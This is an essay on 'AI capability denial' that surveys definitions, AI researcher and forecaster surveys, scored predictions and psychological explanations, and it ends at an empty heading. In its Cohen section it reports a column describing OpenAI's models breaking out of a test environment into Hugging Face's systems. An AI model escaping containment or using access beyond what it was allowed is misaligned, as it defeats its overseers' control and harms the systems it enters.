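# Why some people deny that AI will become very powerful

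## What is capability denial, and how does it differ from doubt?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes a human mind, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and how often it succeeds at them. Whether the system is conscious or "really" understands anything is a separate question. People disagree sharply about how capable AI is now and how capable it will become. Some expect systems far beyond human ability within years. Others think such systems are impossible, far off, or a story that companies tell to sell products. Critics of this second group have begun to call its attitude "capability denial".

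Most of the dispute is about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules that somebody wrote. Developers first train the network to guess the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers to improve its guesses. Then they train it further to answer questions, reason through problems and act, for instance by operating a computer.

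Two more terms describe systems that may come later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed way to define that precisely. One definition, which a commenter quotes on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge work. A stricter one requires autonomy, breadth and intelligence together, so a brilliant system that needed constant supervision would not qualify. Two people who give very different dates for "AGI" may therefore expect much the same future. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Clearer Thinking podcast's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) defines it more strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans on every such task.

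### Five claims that a person may reject

"AI will never be that powerful" is a vague sentence. Someone who says it may be rejecting any of these:

1. Current AI is capable.
2. Superintelligence is possible.
3. Superintelligence is near.
4. Superintelligence, or AI close to it, would change much.
5. It would be dangerous.

The linguist Noam Chomsky came close to rejecting the first claim in a March 2023 New York Times essay on ChatGPT. According to the historian Rutger Bregman in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Chomsky thought such programs incapable of real thought and called them a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". This is not quite a rejection, because a program without real thought might still do useful work. *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), quotes other writers who flatly reject the second claim. They hold that only someone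 who fails to understand human intelligence could imagine a computer with more imagination, wisdom or intuition than a person.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, rejects the third claim and little else. He had signed a public statement that ranked AI as a risk alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, and later wished he had paid more attention to its use of the word "extinction". He still took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but agreed with three other researchers that runaway AI is some way off and will need a scientific advance that nobody can foresee.

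Doubt about the fourth claim is often milder. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation published by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, one forecaster imagines a cheap AI system as good as humans at everything. He is only 70 or 80 percent sure that the economy would then grow by more than 30 percent a year. That is a very high standard for "much", and he still thinks AI would probably meet it.

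In the fifth, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say that their work will destroy the world. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, and people who expect AI to stay weak do not found companies with that aim. Accepting that AI will be very capable while rejecting the danger is danger denial, which differs from capability denial and is sometimes close to its opposite.

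These people therefore do not fall on one scale from believer to denier. Schneier rejects the claim that superintelligence is near but takes the danger seriously, while Barnett and his colleagues reject the danger but expect AI to become very capable. The only logical link between these positions is that anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible must also think it is not near. A person can consistently hold, for example, that superintelligence is impossible and that existing systems are already good enough to break into a power grid. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "no barrier in principle" from "perhaps within a decade", and a critic replying to it disputes the timing.

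Careful people also change their minds most often about how soon AI will become very powerful. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes how people forecast that AI would shake up the world sooner after "reasoning" models (LLMs trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared, then in the second half of 2025 moved their forecasts to even later dates than before those models. That December, respected people also thought it would not happen soon.

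### Where the term comes from

People were accused of denying AI risk before they were accused of denying AI capability. Yampolskiy says he used the phrase "AI risk denier" in a 2015 paper, and his 2021 survey sorts objections to AI risk into six categories: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Several of the objections match the five claims, including "Too far" (powerful AI is not near), "Superintelligence is impossible", and the objection that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic. But most of the list has little to do with how powerful AI will become. People who say "We can always just turn it off" accept that AI will be powerful but trust that humans could shut it down, and people who say "Let the smarter beings win" accept that AI would prevail over humans and welcome that outcome.

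Yampolskiy's definition of denial covers "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". Its weakness is that this consensus is largely that of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they already worry. Someone who doubted AI risk in 2021 contradicted one part of a field, whereas someone who denies climate change contradicts climatologists at large. Yampolskiy lists the objection that most AI researchers are not worried under "biased objections". He did see some of the difficulty, and he drew a distinction worth keeping. He thought "denialism" the right word for dismissing risks from existing systems, and "skepticism" the fairer word for future systems, since nobody can test a machine that hasn't been built.

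The charge of denial moved from AI's risks to its capabilities with *Capabilities Denial*, a short post on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. A human supplied the idea, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the text. The post applies the term to people who claim that AI systems are much weaker than they are. It adds that many of these people still fear AI because of its weaknesses, and gives specialists in AI bias as an example. The label was meant to persuade from the start. The human also published the prompt, which told GPT-4 to assume readers already committed to AI safety and to argue that "telling the public they are science deniers is useful".

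About two years later, in autumn 2025, another contributor to the same forum proposed an explanation for how capability denial might spread. The contributor argued that many people, especially in the United States, dislike AI, and that many people also believe that what they dislike is bad in every respect, so they go from believing that AI is harmful to believing that it does not work. A feedback loop could then sustain the belief. Firms that fear a backlash delay automating the jobs that customers would notice, so the public encounters little AI, and what it does encounter is the cheapest kind, which is far behind the best. These poor experiences confirm people's low opinion of AI, which deepens their dislike.

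The contributor argues that capability denial matters because nearly every argument that AI could cause a catastrophe assumes that AI is capable. If the public thinks AI is stupid, people will not press politicians to regulate it, while the companies and their investors, who know better, carry on.

The essay compares capability denial first to belief in a flat earth and then to climate denial, which it presents as the closer match. Both beliefs offer the pleasure of secret knowledge and a community to share it with, but climate denial also protects a way of life, such as driving a big truck or flying often. The comparison is weaker than it looks. People who deny climate change are avoiding a conclusion that would require them to give something up. In the contributor's own account, people deny AI's capabilities mainly because thinking AI is bad leads them to think it is useless. That is a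 different mental process and leads to different predictions. Dislike might just as well lead people to exaggerate what AI can do, as it often does with enemies.

The contributor's main evidence was that Reddit users often dismissed genuine footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated video. This is an odd example of denying AI's capabilities, since it assumes that AI can make realistic video. The contributor acknowledged that the evidence was weak, had found no polling on the question, and presented the argument as a warning about what could happen.

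A commenter on the essay noticed two main groups of people who deny that AI will become very powerful, both full of highly educated people. One consists of progressives who see talk of AI doom as a distraction from politics. The commenter traced their attitude to a kind of humanism. They fight corporate power in the name of a more human society, and the utopian promises that accompany talk of doom remind them of religion. The other group consists of accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, but only those who think of it solely as something that empowers people. Many of them also build their businesses on that optimism. The commenter thought a third group might be people who expect technical or economic limits to hold AI back, because scaling (making models better by making them bigger) has stopped working or because a financial bubble will burst. Religious belief seemed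 to play little part.

This is one commenter's observation, not a study. The commenter also said that most AI safety researchers and activists are progressives and that many accelerationists think AI could escape human control.

### Three genres of denial in the press

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk finds three genres of AI denialism in newspapers and magazines. Articles in the first genre portray chatbots as incompetent, constantly making things up and unable to do basic tasks. This portrayal rejects the first claim, and Mounk calls it the purest form of denialism because anyone who uses chatbots can see that it is wrong. He grants that they still fail at some tasks. For example, when asked to find a half-remembered quotation, they tend to invent one that seems to match perfectly.

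The second genre holds that AI is merely a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from an influential 2021 paper for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. This view is hard to place among the five claims because, as a description of the mechanism, it rejects none of them. It rejects the first or second only with the added premise that a machine of this kind cannot do particular tasks, and Mounk complains that writers don't argue for this premise. He says that if a chatbot does in seconds what took skilled people weeks, the world changes regardless of how the chatbot does it.

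The third genre is the argument that the economic effect has been overstated, which is the fourth claim. Calling this "denialism" is a stretch. Mounk himself concedes that mass disruption of office work and the promised productivity gains had not shown up when he wrote. He attributes the delay to slow organisations and the power of protected professions, and he may well be right, but an economist who reads the same figures and expects a modest effect is not refusing to look at the evidence. None of the three genres is about whether superintelligence is near or would be dangerous.

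### Telling denial from doubt

Some of the people critics call deniers reject the label altogether. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) calls it a way of dismissing opponents of AI out of hand. Mind Matters (2026), a site run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, complains that one much-discussed essay on "AI denialism" names no deniers. Whether or not the label is fair, it is only meaningful if it describes how someone handles evidence, because a person can reach a mistaken conclusion without being a denier.

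Students of other kinds of denial have worked on this. Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee, writing about public health in 2009, listed five marks of denialism, and they carry over to AI with uneven success:

- Conspiracy. The denier explains unwelcome evidence as the product of a plot.
- Fake experts. This mark is nearly useless here, since accomplished AI researchers stand on both sides.
- Selectivity. The denier collects the failures and leaves out the successes, or judges today's systems by a chatbot tried once in 2023.
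- Impossible expectations. Any error at all counts as proof of incompetence, or the standard rises each time a system meets it.
- Misrepresentation and bad logic, such as the leap from "it predicts words" to "so it cannot do the job".

Bregman accuses AI sceptics of moving the goalposts. He says they first called AI fancy autocomplete, then said it could mimic but never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that the AI business was a bubble. But he is describing sceptics as a group, which doesn't show that any one of them changed position. If one person says in 2022 that LLMs cannot reason and another says in 2026 that the companies are overvalued, neither has moved the goalposts. The accusation is fair only against an individual who abandons a failed prediction without admitting that it failed.

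The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied how people avoid knowing about atrocities, distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, people say that an event did not happen. In interpretive denial, they accept that it happened but say it was something other than it appears. In implicatory denial, they accept both the event and what it appears to be, but deny that it has any implications. All three appear in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column from late July 2026 by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some readers told the journalist that the story was a marketing pitch. Others said that a statistical system has no intentions, so calling the incident an attack was a category error. He also sensed a general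 "who cares?" behind their replies.

Cohen's forms of denial need careful use, because honest people also interpret evidence. It was reasonable to ask whether OpenAI gained by presenting a security failure as a sign of its models' strength, and the columnist allows that this version of the argument is stronger, though he still thinks it is wrong. A reinterpretation shows denial when someone makes it before the facts are known and it would have fitted any facts.

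Imagine two people who both say that there will be no superintelligence in their lifetime. One of them, Ines, is a bridge engineer who uses a current model most days. She accepts that it writes better code than she does and that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. She doubts that AI can handle long, messy projects in which nobody can check the answer quickly, because she thinks training works best where checking is easy. She says she would change her mind if an AI system ran a months-long engineering project without a human rescuing it. Two years ago she named an easier test, a model passed it, and she told her colleagues that she had been wrong. She could be wrong again, but nothing in her reasoning is denial.

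Her neighbour Karl still talks about the time he tried a free chatbot in 2023 and it invented a quotation. When he is shown a good result on a published test, he says the answers leaked. If the questions were kept secret, he says the company paid the testers, though he has no evidence that it did. When the mathematicians confirm a proof, he says computers have always been good at sums. Ines once asked him what an AI would have to do to impress him, and he told her it was all marketing. Karl may turn out to be right about superintelligence, but only by luck.

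## Who expects AI to stay limited, and how well have they forecast?

Few people who work on AI share Karl's kind of certainty. Between 1 and 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers in the field. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only four respondents (3.9 percent) thought such a system was impossible, while 22.3 percent thought it already existed.

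Many more, 52.4 percent, said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 percent were confident that current methods were enough. But 66 percent thought AGI either existed already or was at most five years away. Since 52.4 and 66 percent add up to more than 100 percent, at least 18 percent of the sample must have held both views. A researcher who says today's methods aren't enough may therefore still expect AGI soon. The sample is too small to support much more detailed conclusions.

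### The dates AI researchers give

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group of researchers since 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. They estimated the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The combined estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, so they are nearly two years old.

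The date researchers forecast has moved earlier with each new survey. If they had been weighing the evidence well, surprises should have pushed the date later about as often as earlier, so the repeated shifts earlier suggest that they kept underestimating AI progress. This is weak evidence, though, because the first shift was tiny and the respondents changed between surveys.

A bigger problem is that the answer depends heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50 percent date was 2042. When it asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because a machine that could do every task could do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they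 think differences in wording and definition may explain part of it. People can therefore cite the same survey as evidence that experts expect human-level AI soon or that they don't, depending on which date they quote.

The results also depend on who answers, and only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the dates too early. There is also a bias toward later dates. AI Impacts drew its sample from people who publish at academic venues, where the leading AI companies publish less and less, so the people closest to the strongest systems are probably under-represented.

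That second bias would matter if company researchers see things differently, and some evidence suggests they do. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The researchers agreed that it was possible, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because company staff see newer systems or because they have more reason to believe in what they are building, and we can't tell which from 25 interviews.

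### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same questions of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the public group are unusually engaged participants from previous studies, and the institute reweights their answers to match the population.

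The Forecasting Research Institute asked this panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Many people would say AGI had arrived well before a system met all these conditions.

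Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 percent. Panelists then gave a year, assuming that this happened. The median expert's year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the 50 percent chance of arrival by 2050 gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by then, although medians don't strictly multiply, so it would be misleading to report that experts expect AGI by 2050. The 20 percent left over from the first question includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that the panel fails to recognise, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that AGI is impossible.

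The groups differ more on a question about software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The panel forecast when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of eight hours or more, and what length of task a model would complete at that rate by the end of 2026. The institute also asked how AI would rank by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

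| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average expected importance of AI in 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public expects slower progress than specialists do, and specialists expect far slower progress than the people who run AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

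The panel's answers may also understate the strongest doubts. In another question, respondents chose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, objects that they could not choose "none of these". Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had to choose that scenario.

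### Disliking AI and doubting it

The public panel is more pessimistic about AI and also expects slower progress. This roughly fits the theory that disliking AI leads people to doubt it will become powerful, but these are group averages. They don't show that the people who dislike AI are the same people who doubt it, or that one attitude causes the other. The public may instead expect slower progress because it follows AI less closely.

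Another poll fits that theory badly. YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. People who think AI is useless don't usually expect it to escape human control. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

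The public panel's slow dates don't necessarily conflict with most Americans expecting uncontrollable AI, because the questions differed. The panel had to name a year, whereas SmarterArticles describes the YouGov question as being about whether AI would become uncontrollable, with no deadline. A person can consistently expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2037 and escape human control in 2070. The answers to the YouGov poll may also be shallow. In other polling from 2025, fewer than 1 percent of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, which would be surprising if half of them sincerely expected AI to destroy humanity soon.

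None of this shows whether the left doubts AI's capability more than the right does. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares experts, superforecasters and the public, but does not divide the public by party, ideology, education or use of AI. SmarterArticles gives totals for the whole YouGov sample. A proper test would be to ask people whether AI's abilities are exaggerated, or whether AI will surpass humans, and compare the answers across those groups. It would also have to separate heavy users from everyone else, because a difference between parties might come from differences in who uses AI at work.

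Polls about mood don't measure how powerful people expect AI to become. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. A translator who expects AI to take her job would answer "concerned", but so would a teacher who thinks chatbots are worthless and fill his pupils' essays with errors. If one political party turned out to be more concerned than the other, the poll wouldn't show whether more of its members were like the translator or the teacher.

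### Forecasts that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an earlier tournament, in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

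The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, so their underestimates of AI need an explanation specific to AI.

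The newer panel made similar mistakes. In November and December 2025 it forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

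The forecast was clearly too low, but the error looks larger than it was because the set had only 15 problems. The experts had in effect forecast two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models had collectively.

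The forecasts of task length for the end of 2026 also look low, although the year isn't over. When the survey opened, the longest task a model could do with 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the length would double about every seven months. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to those of the experts and superforecasters.

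### Forecasts that were too high

People who expect rapid progress have had their forecasts scored as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people whom the AI Digest, an online publication, recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Half expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. If people who expect rapid progress habitually exaggerate, this group's forecasts should show it.

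| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
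| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated how well AI would repair software and, by a wide margin, how much the public would care. But their two largest errors about AI itself, on cybersecurity and revenue, were underestimates. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, which explains some of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that if they had started from the right figure and applied the fastest growth that forecasters commonly assumed, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

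The most famous forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. They later graded it themselves and judged that events were moving more slowly than it described. This counts against the scenario, though less than it would against a plain prediction, since a scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. One co-author, Eli Lifland, at one point put his median date for AGI at around 2031. The group has since moved its dates slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a forecast of when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

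Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, have also moved their AGI dates later at times, much as Wiblin describes for late 2025. In doing so, they admitted that their earlier dates looked too soon, but most of those dates are still in the future, so the forecasts haven't failed yet.

### Why a wrong forecast is not denial

Underestimating AI does not by itself make someone a denier. The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest's survey underestimated AI revenue, yet few people anywhere expected more from AI than they did.

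Judging an error also requires considering what the forecaster could reasonably have known. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Predicting little change is therefore a sensible place to start, even though it did badly on AI. One event happening after someone gave it a 2.3 percent chance doesn't prove much either, because unlikely things do happen. Several such misses in the same direction are more serious, and the forecasters should have asked what they were getting wrong about AI.

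Many forecasters who expected AI to stay limited seem to have revised their views. In 2022 the superforecasters doubted AI more than the experts did, but by spring 2026 the institute's superforecasters expected both eight-hour tasks and AGI earlier than its experts did. The two groups of superforecasters may not have been the same people, so a cleaner comparison is between ratings of AI's likely importance that the same panelists gave in summer 2025 and nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, while the public's barely changed. Revising a bad forecast is the opposite of what critics mean by denial. The public's small change doesn't show denial either, since many people may not have seen the new evidence.

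People can also agree about the next test result and still disagree by decades about AGI. Ege Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, has argued for dates several decades away, and Epoch AI contrasts him with Lifland. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AI that can do everything, rather than how fast scores will rise. A high score refutes someone who said no model would reach it, but it is much weaker evidence against the views of someone who expected it and thinks it matters little.

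This may be why short-term accuracy has so far done little to settle the argument. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people answered the short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

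## What psychological causes have been proposed and tested?

Psychology, and not only test results, may help explain what people expect from AI. This idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory behind computers, defended the possibility of thinking machines against nine objections. The second, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't think.

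Turing thought that fear of the consequences influences most people who consider whether machines can think, though they seldom say so openly. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they must be, since then nothing can take their place. He expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He offered no evidence for any of this, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate than refutation.

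The evidence so far goes against his guess about intellectuals. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect faster progress than the public does, but they also know more about AI, which could hide the effect he proposed.

Later in the same paper, Turing gave an explanation for disbelief that does not involve fear. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and naturally concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who reason sensibly from too small a sample and decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

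The two explanations lead to different predictions about how people react to a better machine. Someone who doubts AI because past machines were poor should change their mind after seeing a better one, while someone who doubts it out of dread has a reason to avoid seeing it or to explain away what they saw.

### Threat to what makes humans special

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people who discussed its victories often sounded defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested an explanation based on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. If people now see AI as a rival group, they might redefine humanity around whatever AI lacks.

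Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of them, such as using logic and language, and that the other ten, such as humour, morality and love, were distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Then about 800 people read an article and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Half read about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin report the same pattern, which they call the "AI effect", across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants.

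The experiments are good evidence that news about AI changes how people describe humanity. They provide little evidence about whether it makes people deny what AI can do, because nobody asked the readers about that. A reader could decide that love is more central to being human than she had thought and still believe that AI will out-reason everyone by 2030. Santoro and Monin also predicted that readers would downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, for instance by deciding that logic is less central to being human. That would have been closer to denial, because it would have meant moving the goalposts, but the readers didn't do it.

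The preliminary survey was more relevant to the question. Its 200 respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations and remembering things, which ordinary computers had done better than people for decades. Perhaps they took "doing computations" to include understanding the purpose of a calculation. But they hadn't read anything threatening first, so their answers can't show that threat lowered their opinion of AI.

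All four experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. People also do not always insist that they are different from machines. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which machines with social and emotional skills led participants to see a humanlike mind in them, and then to judge real people as less human. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities unlike a human's, because participants then contrasted people with the machines.

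### Motivated reasoning

People may find powerful AI unwelcome because it threatens human pride or because they fear for their jobs or their children's future. Motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, could turn any of these concerns into disbelief. For example, an illustrator might search a good AI picture for mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, but not ask whether a newer model would have improved on a bad one. Both pictures are real evidence, but she examines the good one much harder because she doesn't welcome what it suggests about AI.

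In 1987, the psychologist Ziva Kunda tested whether people are more skeptical of claims that threaten them. She had women and men read an article claiming that caffeine raised the risk of a disease in women. Among the women, heavy caffeine consumers found the article less convincing than light consumers did. Among the men, who were not at risk, heavy and light consumers were about equally convinced. If heavy consumers had doubted the article only because they knew more about caffeine, the men would have shown the same difference. The experiment shows that people can doubt a claim because it threatens them, but it did not test whether people doubt AI's power for that reason.

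PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, applies several psychological ideas to AI. It suggests that people reject claims that clash with their beliefs, expect life to go on as normal even in a disaster, and avoid thinking about death. These proposals aren't backed by experiments on how people think about AI, and they mostly concern danger. A person who can't bear the thought of extinction can escape it by believing either that AI will stay weak or that it will be powerful and kind. Dread could therefore produce either capability denial or danger denial, and dread alone doesn't explain which one a person adopts.

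Identity could also be a motive, if people doubt AI because everyone on their side does. Arguments about the political left often assume this. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Political orientation did not correlate significantly with attitudes to AI, fear of the singularity or other feelings about it, but a survey this small could easily miss a weak link.

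It also could not have detected disbelief. One item asked whether respondents were concerned that AI would surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable. Someone who thinks AI can't surpass human intelligence would get the same low fear score as someone who expects it to do so and is confident it will go well.

### Denial as a stage of grief

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI, has made the boldest claim about motives, because he applies it to society as a whole. His article *The rise of AI denialism* appeared in Big Think in late 2025, a few months after OpenAI's GPT-5 received mixed reviews. Commentators were saying that AI progress had stalled, AI output was "slop" and the boom was a bubble. Rosenberg thought these claims were absurd and asked why the public believed them.

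He answered that society had entered denial, the first stage of grief. He argued that humans think of themselves as the superintelligent species and can't face the prospect of losing that position. He saw the same reluctance in people who insist that machines will never match human creativity or emotional intelligence. He gave a second version of the argument in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, where he described talk of a bubble as a "societal defense mechanism". As evidence against a bubble, he cited a Deloitte survey in which 85 percent of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025, but investment also rises while a bubble is growing.

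Before Rosenberg made this comparison, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton had sorted reactions to AI in the same way in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*.

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objected that Rosenberg names no denier and that his argument shifts partway through from "denialism", the rejection of established facts despite strong evidence, to "denial", a common human reaction to discomfort. Rosenberg needs the first to show that the sceptics are wrong and the second to explain why they are sceptics, but he doesn't show that anyone is guilty of either. Stevens called the result "poisoning the well", since a reader who thinks the critics are grieving won't listen to what they say.

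Stevens is right about the missing names and the shift in meaning. He is less fair when he suggests that Rosenberg avoids the sceptics' arguments altogether. Rosenberg does answer the objection that true creativity requires inner motivation. He replies that a machine whose work rivals an artist's will take the artist's job whatever its inner life. Stevens also sets a very high bar for what counts as denialism. His examples are claims that almost nobody makes, such as "AI doesn't exist" and "AI systems never improve".

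Rosenberg's theory has other problems. Its five stages come from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, who based them on her work with dying patients, and later research has cast doubt on them. When Maciejewski and colleagues (2007) studied 233 bereaved people, acceptance was more common than disbelief even in the first months. The stages can also be made to fit almost anyone, since doubting that AI is powerful counts as denial, objecting to it counts as anger, and agreeing with Rosenberg counts as acceptance. And a society in denial would not produce poll results like YouGov's, in which most Americans thought AI was likely to escape human control.

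### What Bengio and Hinton say about themselves

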